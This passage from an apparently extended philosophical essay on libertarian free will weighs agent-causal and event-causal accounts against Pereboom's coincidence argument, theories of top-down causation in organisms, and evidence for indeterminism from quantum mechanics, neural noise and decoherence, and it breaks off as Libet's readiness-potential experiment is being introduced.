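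Runyan questions whether we have any evidence for the fixed probabilities in Pereboom's example. Pereboom assumes that the same probability applies on many occasions and can't change with what the person does in between. Runyan argues that findings in neuroscience suggest that the probability of a piece of behaviour fluctuates and depends partly on what the person does. He also points out that if a nervous system is indeterministic, even a complete statistical model of it will contain an error term for the difference between the best prediction and what happens. Perhaps the model has errors because it leaves out the agent.

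But fluctuating probabilities don't remove the coincidence. Suppose the probability of the act is 0.2 on 500 occasions and 0.44 on the other 500. The expected total is still 320, and the standard deviation is slightly smaller than before (about 14). Even if people's earlier choices alter the later probabilities, each choice will still have some probability under the laws, given everything that has happened by then, and the total should stay close to the sum of those probabilities. The error term has the same problem, because a probabilistic law specifies how the errors should be distributed. If agents were responsible for the errors, they would have to produce them in just that pattern.

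Runyan is right that nobody has established such laws for human decisions. Pereboom is extrapolating from the success of physics elsewhere, which is reasonable if you think brains are made of the same stuff as everything else. An agent-causal libertarian who believes that people have powers their parts lack may not accept the extrapolation.

### If the laws already include Leo

Pereboom treats the agent as an extra cause whose choices must somehow match probabilities fixed independently of her. On Clarke's integrated account, however, a law of nature already ties the agent to her reasons. A probability of 0.32, for example, is the probability that the agent and her reasons together produce the decision. The agent doesn't have to match a separate physical process, so there is no coincidence to explain.

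Pereboom might object that Leo is then not free, because he can't depart from the law. Clarke argued in "Are We Free to Obey the Laws?" (2010) that freedom does not require the ability to depart from the laws, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him as contesting the claim that agent causation must be lawless. When Leo decides at noon, a law that gives honesty a probability of 0.32 leaves him able either to tell the truth or to lie. To be responsible for that choice, he doesn't also need to control the proportion of truths across thousands of choices.

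Pereboom says that a free agent could refrain every time, and a statistical law allows this. The probability of refraining 1,000 times in a row is 0.68¹⁰⁰⁰, which is extremely small but not zero. A deterministic law, by contrast, rules out all but one option on each occasion. *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* (2023) draws the same distinction and concludes that Pereboom's argument works for deterministic laws but fails for statistical ones.

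The drawback of Clarke's reply, as the two Leos showed, is that the agent makes no detectable difference. No physicist has needed the law that requires Leo's participation, either. Clarke's account is therefore consistent with physics, but physics gives us no reason to believe it. A reductive naturalist would leave out both the law and the additional cause for simplicity.

### Does a propensity make Leo a chance process?

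O'Connor can't use Clarke's law, because he holds that Leo alone causes the intention. He and Jacobs instead argue that reasons give a person's power a certain propensity to produce each possible intention. If Leo's reasons give him a propensity of 0.32 to form the intention to tell the truth, we should expect people in his position to form it about 32 per cent of the time. Similarly, we expect a certain proportion of strontium-90 atoms to decay in a year because each atom has a propensity to decay.

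Pereboom asks what mechanism could make a truly free agent conform to such a frequency. O'Connor can answer that none is needed, since no mechanism makes the atoms conform to theirs either. But one could then object that Leo has become a chance process like the atom. Although his propensity explains the long-run frequency, nothing explains why he told the truth on this occasion.

I don't think the complaint is quite right, because a propensity is a fact about how likely Leo is to use his power in a certain way, not a second cause that uses it for him. If a woman tells the truth 95 times out of 100, that rate doesn't cause her to tell it. So if Leo exercises control in causing his intention, he can still do so when there is a certain probability that he will cause it.

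But O'Connor's reply makes it harder to say how Leo differs from a chance process. An agent-causal libertarian wanted to say that the physical probabilities left open what Leo would do and that Leo then settled it, but on O'Connor's account his settling it has a probability too. If atoms are also substances with propensities, what distinguishes Leo from them is that he understands his options and acts for a purpose, and an event-causal libertarian can say the same.

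O'Connor also has to explain why the propensity of Leo's power and the probability of the physical event B are both 0.32. Leo's reasons fix the first, whereas the physical laws and the state of his brain fix the second. If his reasons are states of his brain, or if those states fix them, we would expect the numbers to match, but then physical facts fix how likely he is to make each decision. If his reasons are independent of his brain, there is still a coincidence, now between two sets of probabilities.

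Some philosophers doubt that free choices have objective probabilities at all. Vicens (2015), in *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice*, argues that neither introspection nor the metaphysics of causation gives us reason to believe in them. Leo may feel that one reason is stronger than another, but he doesn't feel a pull of exactly 0.32. Conti, in *Against an Argument for Objective Probabilities of Undetermined Choices*, similarly denies that being more motivated to choose an option implies that there is an objective probability of choosing it.

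These doubts count against O'Connor's propensities, but they don't make it any easier to reconcile agent causation with physical law. If B occurs exactly when Leo decides to tell the truth, and that decision has no probability, it is hard to see how B could have one. Pereboom supposes that the physical laws give every physical event a probability, but they would then not give one to B.

### A nonphysical cause in the gap

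Meixner (2019) is less worried about such laws. He thinks the supposedly scientific arguments against libertarian free will are really metaphysical, and that they fail. His main point, made in a review of an article on Christian List's theory of free will, is that even if a physical system allows more than one continuation of its past, the actual continuation need not be a matter of chance, because something else may determine it.

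Meixner goes much further than O'Connor or Clarke by proposing that higher organisms have a nonphysical organ, the "Domindar", which detects indeterminacy in the large-scale world and restricts it. *New Perspectives for a Dualistic Conception of Mental Causation* likewise gives a nonphysical self a place in evolution. This account requires the large-scale physical world to be indeterministic enough to affect the survival and well-being of living things.

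Meixner is right that "undetermined" doesn't mean "random", and this helps against Kim. Physicists may discover that earlier physical events don't guarantee B, but the claim that nothing else could contribute to B is a further, philosophical one. The point helps less against Pereboom. Probabilistic laws leave each choice open, but they also lead us to expect about 320 acts in 1,000, and a nonphysical cause must either match that frequency or change it.

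The appeal to evolution makes this problem worse. If a nonphysical organ evolved because it helped animals survive, it must have made them do useful things more often than physical causes alone would have. Meixner's picture therefore seems to require the organ to override physical probabilities, and we still have no evidence that this happens.

### Inside the black box

We might make progress by asking exactly how an agent-cause combines with the physical causes of a decision. Waegell, McQueen and Adlam (2023), in *The Generative Programs Framework*, try to model this. They represent a physical theory as a program that generates the observed data, and draw a graph whose arrows show which variables the program uses to compute which others. Some variables, called *original vertices*, don't depend on anything else in the program.

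To model an event with two possible outcomes, they take an original number *v*₁ between 0 and 1 and compare it with a probability *v*₂, which earlier physical events can fix. Suppose that those events give Leo's telling the truth a probability of 0.32. The program then works like this:

- If *v*₁ is 0.32 or less, Leo tells the truth.
- If *v*₁ is more than 0.32, Leo lies.

Waegell and colleagues treat this as a form of event-causal libertarianism and think it makes the disappearing agent problem easy to see. Leo's character and history may set the 0.32, but *v*₁, the number that selects the outcome, is independent of both, so it is unclear what it has to do with him.

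They model agent causation on Clarke's account as a "black box" that combines information about earlier physical events with a free volition to produce the decision. If the physical information alone fixed the decision, the volition would make no difference. So the information seems to fix a probability, and the volition selects an outcome in accordance with it. The volition then does just what *v*₁ did, and information flows in the same way on both libertarian theories.

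Waegell and colleagues think that an agent-causal libertarian can keep the theories distinct only by refusing to analyze the agent's inner process in this way. She must say that the process is neither deterministic nor random, although no known kind of information processing fits that description. They leave open whether this refutes her, and allow that she might say the process is beyond human understanding.

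Her better reply is that the graph shows what depends on what, but not whether the cause is a substance or an event. The same graph can fit both a theory on which Leo himself selects the outcome and one on which he doesn't. However, a variable must be able to take different values, and Leo is the same person whether he tells the truth or lies. What varies is how he uses his power. The theory therefore has to explain what it is for him to use it one way rather than the other, if that isn't just another event in him.

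It also has to explain how the values are spread over many choices. The framework gives original vertices no objective probabilities. Someone using the program to make predictions treats every value of *v*₁ as equally likely, so she expects Leo to tell the truth 32 per cent of the time. If his volitions had values of 0.32 or less in 40 per cent of cases, he would tell the truth about 400 times in 1,000. An agent-causal libertarian who wants the physical probabilities to hold must explain why people's volitions are spread so evenly. She can't appeal to their reasons for honesty or lying, because those reasons already helped set the figure of 0.32.

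## Can a whole organism act on its own parts?

If Leo is a physical thing and directly causes an intention, he changes what happens in his own brain. This would be top-down causation, in which a whole acts on its own parts. Some agent-causal theorists hope that biology can make this idea scientifically credible, since organisms seem to control their parts all the time. But "control" can mean something that every biologist accepts or something for which nobody has direct evidence.

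### How a bacterium swims towards food

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by chemotaxis. Receptors in its membrane bind food molecules and set off a chain of chemical signals inside the cell. These signals alter the motion of its flagella, the filaments that drive it through the water. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) stress that the cell's metabolic state constantly modulates this chain, so the same food can lead to different swimming. To explain what a signalling molecule does at a given moment, we have to mention the state of the rest of the cell.

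In the weak form of top-down causation, a bacterium's organisation affects what its molecules do. The membrane keeps them together, and each does things among its neighbours that it would not do in a test tube, but every influence on a molecule still comes from other molecules, by ordinary chemistry. In the strong form, the whole bacterium would have a power to change what its molecules do, and its parts and their arrangement would not account for that power. A chemist who knew where every molecule was, and how such molecules behave elsewhere, would then predict the bacterium's swimming wrongly or incompletely. This account of chemotaxis doesn't require the strong form.

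Craver and Bechtel, in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, think that the weak form is the only intelligible one. When the bacterium swims, its molecules travel with it, but the swimming doesn't make them travel, because their travelling is part of what the swimming consists in. On their analysis, one molecule can affect another and the cell can affect the water around it, but the cell is made up of its own molecules and doesn't cause what they do. A reductive naturalist can accept this, but an agent-causal libertarian needs Leo to do something that his neurons don't do together.

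### Cats, wheels and swimmers

Helen Steward thinks the problem of free will begins with animals, before there are human beings. *Action as Downward Causation* (Steward 2017) contrasts a cat with a piece of potassium. Potassium skids across water and catches fire, but it doesn't settle what happens, because its properties and circumstances dictate what it does. A hungry cat with one bowl of wet food and one of dry may be bound to eat, but Steward finds it very unnatural to think that the past and the laws of nature also fixed which bowl it would start with and how it would chew each mouthful. She holds that the cat settles these things as it eats, and that every action, not just free human action, requires an open future.

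The cat can't move its jaw unless neurons fire in its motor cortex, so we need to explain how the cat makes them fire. If it has to do something earlier in its brain, the same question arises about that. Steward sees two ways to stop the regress. Either an immaterial self starts the process, or the animal's activity consists in the activity of its parts. She rejects the immaterial self and proposes that the animal contributes by controlling the neural process while it is happening, rather than by intervening beforehand.

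Steward's best example is a woman swimming lengths. Habit coordinates most of the woman's strokes and breathing, but she may have to slow down for someone in her lane, stop to greet a friend, or get out because the fire alarm is ringing. Steward suggests that instincts and habits can't cover every such situation, and that some animals therefore evolved a discretionary power to organise their own subsystems.

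Steward borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry to show that wholes can affect their parts at all. When a wheel rolls downhill, its shape carries every molecule in it around. Jaegwon Kim would object that the molecules and the bonds between them make up the shape, so they are enough to cause the motion. Steward replies that molecules don't gather into wheels by themselves. A wheelwright needed tools, materials and a plan to make the wheel. If we described only the molecular events, it would look like an enormous coincidence that they all occurred in the right places and order.

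This is a good point about explanation, but it concerns how the wheel came to exist. Kim can still ask what the existing wheel does that its molecules don't. Steward also discusses a boulder that the sea has worn smooth. The boulder's overall shape helps to explain how it wears, but she grants that nothing in this case counts against determinism. So a whole can dominate its parts in this sense even if the past has settled everything they will do, and the openness the cat needs must come from something else.

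Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, replies that Steward needs a stronger argument that agency is incompatible with determinism, and also with a standard version of indeterminism. The claim about indeterminism matters for physics because, if chance events in the cat's neurons are not enough for the cat to settle anything, a physical theory that gave the probability of every neural event would apparently still leave out the cat's own contribution. Steward concedes in the abstract of *Agency, Substance Causation, and Top-Down Causation* (2012) that it is a very difficult question how causation by an animal could fail to reduce to causation by its parts.

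### What matters to the whole organism

Potter and Mitchell try to answer this question without positing anything beyond biology. They think a living thing can fail to be a real cause in three ways: its behavior might be caused entirely by its surroundings, by one of its parts, or by its smallest particles. They propose eight criteria that together are meant to rule out all three. An organism can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

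- **Thermodynamic autonomy:** a boundary separates the organism from its surroundings and lets it stay out of equilibrium with them.
- **Persistence:** it maintains its organisation while its atoms come and go.
- **Endogenous activity:** it is active without an outside trigger. In brain scans, for example, a task typically adds only 1 to 2 per cent to the background activity of the relevant areas.
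- **Holistic integration:** its parts influence one another so thoroughly that no single part or pathway produces its behaviour.
- **Low-level indeterminacy:** its present microphysical state doesn't determine its next one.
- **Multiple realisability:** different microscopic arrangements can make up the same larger pattern and have the same effect.
- **Historicity:** evolution and learning have shaped how it responds.
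- **Agent-level normativity:** things are good or bad for the organism as a whole, since natural selection favours whole organisms that survive and reproduce.

The last three criteria involve the agent most directly. A typical neuron fires when enough input reaches it within a short time, so it can respond in the same way to many different patterns of input. Evolution and learning have tuned these responses to what matters for the animal. Food is good for *E. coli*, for instance, because its ancestors did better when they swam towards it. The binding of a food molecule triggers the swimming, but we also need this history to explain why the cell responds to that molecule in that way. Potter and Mitchell conclude that patterns of neural activity have their effects because of what they mean to the whole organism.

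These accounts don't require a new force, and known physics could be complete. They do rely on quantum indeterminacy to leave room for higher-level causes, but it is hard to see how an organism could make use of that indeterminacy. If the structure of its brain makes one outcome more likely, a physicist who took the structure into account would already have included that effect in the probability. If the structure makes no difference, the outcome is just chance.

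*Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* suggests that molecular randomness lets organisms select the outcomes that serve their purposes. The immune system does something like this when it produces many random variants of an antibody and multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind best. But ordinary chemistry can do the selecting, so this is the weak form again. The same paper argues that the state of every particle in your body can't determine your future actions, because you will respond to information that hasn't reached you yet. That is true, but determinism is a claim about the state of the whole world, which includes the sources of that information.

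Potter and Mitchell's agent causation is also a weaker notion than O'Connor's, although they quote his description of the agent's power as "ontologically primitive". They argue that neurons don't have beliefs and brains don't have intentions. They say that the *agent's having* an intention has effects, and that all such states, considered together with their history and connections, just are agent causation. But an agent's having an intention is a state, so Franklin could agree and call it event causation. Potter and Mitchell also say that agent causation in their sense is not sufficient for free will.

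### Powers that the parts don't have

O'Connor needs the strong form. On his view, the emergent power belongs to the whole person, although it depends on the parts to exist. Having this power also makes Leo an individual in his own right, and not just a great many particles close together. Leo causes an intention by using the power, and his neurons then do something they would not otherwise have done.

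In *Emergent agent causation*, Morales (2023) quotes Pereboom as saying that, if O'Connor is right, particles in the brain could depart from the "ordinary laws", those that physicists could discover without considering any higher-level properties. O'Connor similarly suggests that a protein molecule might have an emergent power over its own atoms. This needn't break any law of nature, because the ordinary laws might hold only where no emergent power is at work. But physicists who knew only those laws would have an incomplete account of how particles behave.

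Morales defends a related view on which the agent emerges from mental events. He understands a substance as a lasting organisation of states and events. A table is a reducible substance, because its mass, volume and other overall properties fix everything it can do. An emergent substance is one whose behaviour is *not* a mathematical function, however complicated, of the events that make it up. It can act on those events if two conditions hold:

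- (i) The lower-level causes leave open what will happen next.
- (ii) The emergent whole narrows down these possibilities and selects among them.

Morales requires more openness than most libertarians do. He argues that a free agent must be *anomic*, which means that no law fixes even the probabilities of her decisions. In his example, Alice has moral, egoistic and sentimental reasons, each favouring a different decision. If only events were causes, the probabilities of the three decisions might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose instead that Alice emerges from her reasons with a new power, and that a law of nature makes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. According to Morales, she still isn't free, because earlier circumstances and the laws have fixed these probabilities too. If she is free, she fixes the probabilities herself at the time, and she can raise the probability of the moral decision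 as high as 1.

This is a clear account of what the whole does, but it creates a new problem about luck. Suppose that Alice sets the probability of the moral decision at 0.7 and then makes the egoistic one. She seems to be like the archer whose arrow the wind blows off course, since she has already done her part and chance determines the outcome. Morales replies that she has control because she could have chosen different probabilities. That may make her responsible for taking the risk, but it doesn't show that she controlled the result. She avoids the problem only if she sets one of the probabilities at 1, in which case intermediate probabilities contribute nothing to her control.

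Morales argues that Alice breaks no physical laws because she only selects among possibilities they leave open. But he needs those laws to leave the *probabilities* open, and quantum theory is not known to do this. His evidence that wholes can be more than their parts includes quantum entanglement, in which two particles have a joint state that their separate states don't determine. Entanglement is an example of holism, but quantum theory gives exact probabilities for measurements on the pair, so entanglement doesn't support the claim that the laws leave probabilities open. Morales accepts that whether any anomic agents exist is an empirical question.

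### Forms and thermal substances

*Hylomorphists*, who follow Aristotle and Aquinas, reject the emergentist approach of starting with the parts and asking what the whole adds. They hold that every substance has matter and a form, and that the form makes the matter into one thing of a certain kind, with the powers of that kind. Leo's form makes his molecules parts of Leo, rather than pushing them about. On William Simpson's version, the powers they have as parts depend at every moment on the whole.

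Robert Koons extends the idea to inanimate things such as bodies of water, which he calls *thermal substances*. Thermal substances have definite properties, such as temperature and chemical composition, whereas a quantum particle may have no definite position until something measures it. Koons concludes that organisms and thermal substances are the basic things in nature, and that particles are only passing features of them.

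Hylomorphists think this helps with a difficulty in physics. The basic equation of quantum mechanics describes particles as spread over many possible positions, yet measuring instruments always show a single result. If the instruments are nothing but particles, it is hard to see where the definite result comes from. Simpson adopts a theory on which the large-scale surroundings of a quantum system help to determine how it comes to have a definite state. On this version of hylomorphism, the powers of particles are never enough to fix where matter ends up, so microphysics is incomplete everywhere, not only in brains.

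Donald Davidson complained that agent causation explains nothing, and one can say the same of forms. In *Quantum Action and Substance Causation*, Breidenbach and Sadasivan (2025) answer both this charge and the exclusion argument. They borrow from Aquinas the idea that a substance's parts act as its instruments. A carpenter and her saw don't compete to cut the wood, and likewise Leo and his neurons need not compete to cause his decision. In another 2025 paper, Breidenbach argues that each part of a whirlpool influences the whole, and that the whole also exerts its own influence. To show what forms explain, Breidenbach and Sadasivan point out that no single water molecule is wet, and say that the form of water determines its molecules to exhibit wetness.

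The comparison with instruments shows that a whole and its parts could both be causes, but it doesn't show that the whole is one. Wetness is a poor example, because the attractions between water molecules seem to explain it, and a reductionist will say that "form" is just a name for the result. Quantum measurement is a better example, since it has no agreed explanation. But other interpretations give large objects no special powers, and no experiment has yet decided between them. Even if Koons and Simpson are right, they would still have to say what is special about the powers that come with Leo's form, since a cup of water also has a form but makes no choices.

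### Wholes in a predictable world

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, gives wholes an even more exclusive role. It measures how far a system's causal influence on itself exceeds that of its separate parts, and it identifies a conscious being with a system in which this measure reaches a maximum. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) argue that such a whole exists in its own right and that its neurons do not exist in addition to it. On this view, Leo causes his decision. His neurons can't cause it, or exclude him as its cause, because only what exists can be a cause.

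This theory doesn't require known physics to be incomplete. Tononi and colleagues expect that a sufficiently detailed simulation of Leo's neurons could predict his choice before he made it, and they think he would be no less free. To be free, he must be conscious of several alternatives, whether or not more than one of them could really happen. They do think indeterminism matters in the long term, because it keeps the future from being fixed in advance and so makes people responsible for how their free choices go on to change themselves and the world. But they deny that it makes those choices free, and a libertarian can't accept that.

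*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how this could be with an earlier simulation. An artificial creature moves left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others, and it responded correctly 97.7 per cent of the time. Its brain consists of 72 simple, deterministic logic gates, but we can also describe it as seven larger elements. The measure of integration was higher for the larger elements. The researchers found that individual gates accounted for only parts of a movement, and they found a cause of the whole movement only at the larger scale. A critic can accept these results and reject the theory's definition of a cause, since the gates still determine everything the creature does.

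Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, agree with the critic that integration is not enough. Their argument is short. Let *x* be the state of the parts, and let *X* be a property of the whole that depends entirely on *x*, so that *X* = *b*(*x*). Suppose that the next state of the parts depends on both:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*x*ₜ, *X*ₜ)

We can replace *X*ₜ with *b*(*x*ₜ), which gives:

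*x*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*x*ₜ, *b*(*x*ₜ))

The next state now depends only on the present state of the parts, so the property of the whole adds nothing.

Ohmura and colleagues try to solve this by giving the higher level its own law. The system contains a sequence of symbols that specifies an equation, for example that applying two of its large-scale functions in either order must give the same result. Whenever the equation doesn't hold, feedback adjusts the parts until it does. The symbols change according to a separate law, which they identify with the "I". When the symbols change, feedback adjusts the parts to satisfy a new equation, and an action begins. They say that this breaks no physical law.

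That seems right, but only because the symbols must be physical too. A robot built on this plan would have to store them in memory. If we include the state of that memory in *x*, the symbols depend on *x* like everything else, and the same substitution removes them. The model shows how one part of a system can set targets for the rest, as a thermostat does for a boiler, but not that the whole does anything its parts don't. Since the model's law may be deterministic (they call their view "agent determinism"), it also doesn't give Leo more than one open option.

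### If the parts do all the causing

The substitution also makes the problem with weak top-down causation precise. If an organism's organisation is just the arrangement of its parts, then a full description of the parts and their arrangement already covers everything the organisation does.

The best reply is that a cause is what makes a difference to an effect, and the parts may not make that difference. Christian List and Peter Menzies developed this reply to Kim, and Potter and Mitchell use similar reasoning. Suppose Leo tells the truth because he strongly prefers honesty, and his preference consists in a pattern of neural firing that could take many slightly different forms. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, he would still have had the preference and told the truth, so the exact pattern made no difference to what he did. But without the preference, he would have lied. By this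 test, his preference caused his honesty, rather than the exact pattern of firing. A higher-level cause can therefore exclude a lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim expected.

This is a strong reply, and it doesn't require a gap in physics. Kim could answer that a cause must *produce* its effect, not just make a difference to it. A reductionist could also say that what made the difference was the whole range of firing patterns that amount to the preference, and that this is still a fact about neurons. This second answer would still give event-causal theorists what they need, since they only want the preference to be a cause and don't mind if it is a neural state.

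The reply helps agent causation much less, because Leo's preference makes the difference, not Leo himself. It also works best when reasons reliably lead to one action. If Leo is torn and his decision is undetermined, the same reasons might have led him to lie, so they don't make the difference between honesty and lying. If a tiny fluctuation in one neuron tipped the balance, the fluctuation would make the difference. If we loosened the test so that a cause only had to make its effect more likely, Leo's reasons for honesty would pass. But his reasons for lying would also have passed if he had lied, and Pereboom would again ask what settled which decision he made.

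### If the whole adds something

In the strong form, the substitution fails because what the parts do next depends on something besides their present state and the laws that govern them elsewhere. But this is an empirical claim about brains, and nobody has directly observed neurons or particles behaving this way.

O'Connor's best reply is that nobody has calculated what all the particles in a living brain should do and then checked whether they do it. Physicists establish their laws mainly by studying small or carefully isolated systems. Kim's argument doesn't replace the missing test. *What does it mean to be an agent?* points out that the argument assumes a complex system inherits all its causal powers from its parts. Emergentists deny this, so the assumption needs evidence of its own.

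The history of science offers some evidence against strong emergence. In the 1920s, C. D. Broad argued that nobody could deduce how a chemical compound would behave from what its elements do separately or in other combinations. Within a few years, quantum mechanics had begun to explain how atoms form bonds, and chemistry stopped looking like a good example of strong emergence. Morales cites philosophers and scientists who still doubt that chemistry and biology reduce completely to physics. But when we can't derive a cell's behaviour from its molecules, the calculation may just be too hard, so our failure doesn't show that the cell has a new power.

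To find direct evidence that a whole organism acts on its own parts, researchers would first need to understand very well how a certain neuron responds to its inputs and chemical surroundings. They would then have to find that, while the animal is acting, the neuron fires in ways that these factors don't account for, even statistically, and that the difference depends on what the animal is doing. Until they could measure nearly everything that affects the neuron, they would reasonably attribute any surprising result to an input they had missed.

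Even a clear result of this kind would not show that the animal was free. As Alice's case illustrates, a whole could have a new power and still use it exactly as some undiscovered law required. Researchers would have found a cause missing from present physics, but they would still have to find out whether that cause leaves more than one option open.

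## Is there evidence for the indeterminism that both accounts need?

Even if Leo is a cause in his own right, he has libertarian free will only if more than one decision is open to him. An agent-causal libertarian needs this as much as Franklin does. Both also need the physical processes in Leo's brain to leave his decision open, unless mental events are completely independent of physical ones.

### What the brain would have to be like

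Suppose again that Leo decides at noon to tell the truth. Most libertarians need the following to be true of his brain:

- Something happens there that the past and the laws of nature don't fix.
- It happens as he decides, and not only while he is deliberating. (Mele's proposal about what comes to mind drops this condition.)
- It makes a difference to which decision he makes.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If it were undetermined whether one neuron fired a microsecond sooner, Leo's brain would be indeterministic, but he might tell the truth whether or not it did.

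Balaguer requires more, since he thinks a torn decision is fully free only if its options are about equally probable. He also requires the quantum events that settle which option Ralph takes to be *parts* of the decision, which he takes to be a neural event made up of quantum events. If a quantum event half a second earlier had settled which option Ralph took, his conscious choice would not have settled it.

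Balaguer calls it an open scientific question whether any human decision is like this. He argues that we have no good reason to believe that all quantum events, or all neural events, are determined. Neuroscientists use probabilistic theories, and nobody knows whether the probabilities are a simplification or reflect real chance. A critic therefore has to show that torn decisions in particular are determined. Showing that unconscious factors often influence them isn't enough, because Balaguer claims only that some torn decisions are free of such influence.

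This makes Balaguer's view hard to refute, but just as hard to confirm. A researcher who found that people in Ralph's position split evenly would show only that the options were equally probable given what she could measure, while Balaguer needs them to be equally probable given the complete state of the world.

### What quantum mechanics leaves open

In quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation determines how a system's wavefunction changes over time. The wavefunction usually gives probabilities for several possible results of a measurement, but we see only one of them each time. Physicists disagree about why, and about whether chance is involved.

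Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* describes a survey that the journal Nature published in 2025. More than 1,100 researchers, mostly physicists, answered. The table shows the share who favoured each of four interpretations.

| Interpretation | Share | Do earlier events fix the result of a measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | No, on the usual reading |
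| Many worlds | 15% | Every result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% | Yes, because particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | No, because the wavefunction collapses at random |

Another 17 per cent preferred views on which quantum theory describes our knowledge rather than the world itself. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought that their favoured interpretation was correct, as opposed to adequate or useful. Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between* reports an earlier poll in which 64 per cent agreed that randomness is a fundamental concept in nature and nobody preferred Bohm's theory. So most physicists who take a side seem to believe that chance is real, although no experiment has ruled out the alternatives.

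Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, think the evidence is stronger than this. They argue that determinism is false at every level, partly because Bell's theorem seems to exclude the hidden variables that would restore it. This overstates what Bell showed. Experiments based on his theorem exclude theories that are both *realist* (particles have properties whether or not anyone measures them) and *local* (only a thing's immediate surroundings influence it). Bohm's deterministic theory isn't local, so these experiments don't exclude it. In 2025 physicists studying how particles tunnel through barriers argued that the speeds they measured don't fit the theory's predictions, and results of that kind may eventually settle the matter.

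The many-worlds interpretation would be awkward for libertarians in a different way. If Leo's decision depends on a quantum event, then on this interpretation he tells the truth in one branch and lies in another. Neither Leo nor his reasons could then settle which decision occurs, because both decisions occur.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is currently no good evidence that determinism is true. This removes an objection to libertarianism, but libertarian accounts also require indeterminism to occur in the right part of the brain at the right time.

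### Noise and chance in neurons

Neurons are noisy, but this doesn't by itself show that they are indeterministic. The ion channels in their membranes open and close irregularly, and a signal that reaches a synapse sometimes fails to release any transmitter. "Noise" means variation that a model doesn't explain, and such variation may still be determined. How a coin lands is noise to someone who hasn't measured the throw, even if the throw determined the result.

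Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, shows how noise and determinism might fit together. In this model, people make free decisions by using past experience to control the effects of noise in the brain. The noise is deterministic and depends on information at the Planck scale, far below the size of any known particle. This information doesn't exist at the Big Bang, but enters only when something larger depends on it. If so, the early universe and the laws of nature don't entail what Leo will do, and it is unclear whether the model is deterministic in the sense that worries incompatibilists.

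Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff proposed a more exotic process than noise, in which the brain performs quantum computations in *microtubules*, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. This would require a *superposition*, in which a system is in several states at once, to last long enough to affect thought. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called *decoherence*.

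Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long they could last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions both inside and outside. A single collision with another ion or a water molecule is enough to destroy the superposition. If there are *N* ions and each has collisions at a rate Λ, the superposition lasts for about

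τ ≈ 1/(*N*Λ)

Tegmark estimated that a quantum superposition decoheres in roughly 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for a single ion and 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a million ions. For microtubules, a different calculation gave 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so even the longest of these times is far too short for a superposition to affect them.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, replied that Tegmark had assumed the superposed parts of a microtubule would be at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas in Penrose and Hameroff's model the separation is about the size of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller. With this and other corrections, they calculated that coherence would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they thought that ordered water around the microtubules might extend this to between a hundredth and a tenth of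 a second. But they agreed with Tegmark's conclusion about neurons in a superposition of firing and not firing. *Time-Irreversible Quantum-Classical Dynamics of Molecular Models in the Brain* (2025) also rejects coherence over large regions of the brain, and proposes models in which a few shielded quantum variables, perhaps in ion channels, interact with classical ones.

Libertarians don't need to take sides in this dispute. A quantum computer needs superpositions to last, but a chance event can have large effects even if they don't, as the bomb wired to a Geiger counter shows. Decoherence explains why we never see a neuron both firing and not firing, but not why we see one result rather than the other. Tegmark himself imagines someone who counts silently to three and then makes a snap decision to smile or frown. He allows that the outcome may seem random, and says a simulation of the brain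 could reproduce this with a random number generator. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply that reuses Tegmark's title, defends a theory that presupposes a great deal of decoherence in the brain. On this theory, thoughts influence the brain through particular quantum effects that decoherence doesn't disturb.

A better objection is that nothing in the brain seems to amplify single quantum events the way a Geiger counter does. Potter and colleagues reject determinism, but they find little evidence that such events generally affect whether a neuron fires, and no evidence that decisions in mammals generally depend on one neuron firing once. Nervous systems often work in ways that make such details unimportant.

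Potter and colleagues think the brain is open for a different reason, which is that it is chaotic. In the 1960s Edward Lorenz reran a computer simulation of the weather with rounded starting values. The two runs stayed close at first, then diverged until they had nothing in common. People usually take chaos to show that a deterministic system can be unpredictable. But Potter and colleagues argue that physical quantities don't have exact values, because an exact value would have infinitely many digits and a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. If so, the present state of a chaotic system doesn't settle its future. In one simulation of three black holes, the outcome depended on differences smaller than the Planck length.

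This argument assumes that a quantity can't have an exact value unless something stores its digits. That is doubtful, since a stick has a length without containing a record of it. Timing is also a problem, because chaos takes time to turn a tiny difference into a large one. For the planets' orbits, it may take hundreds of millions of years. It would surely be much faster in a brain, where a large molecule collides with others about 10¹⁴ times a second, but Franklin and Balaguer need the decision to be open until Leo makes it. If a small indeterminacy takes several seconds to affect what he does, it occurs while he is still deliberating, which would suit Mele's proposal better than theirs.

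### Libet's clock

Experiments on when people decide have had more influence on the public debate than any of this physics. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked volunteers to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot go round a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards, the volunteers reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of negative voltage over the motor areas of the brain. When the volunteers hadn't planned the movement in advance, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before it, but by their own reports they first felt the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it.

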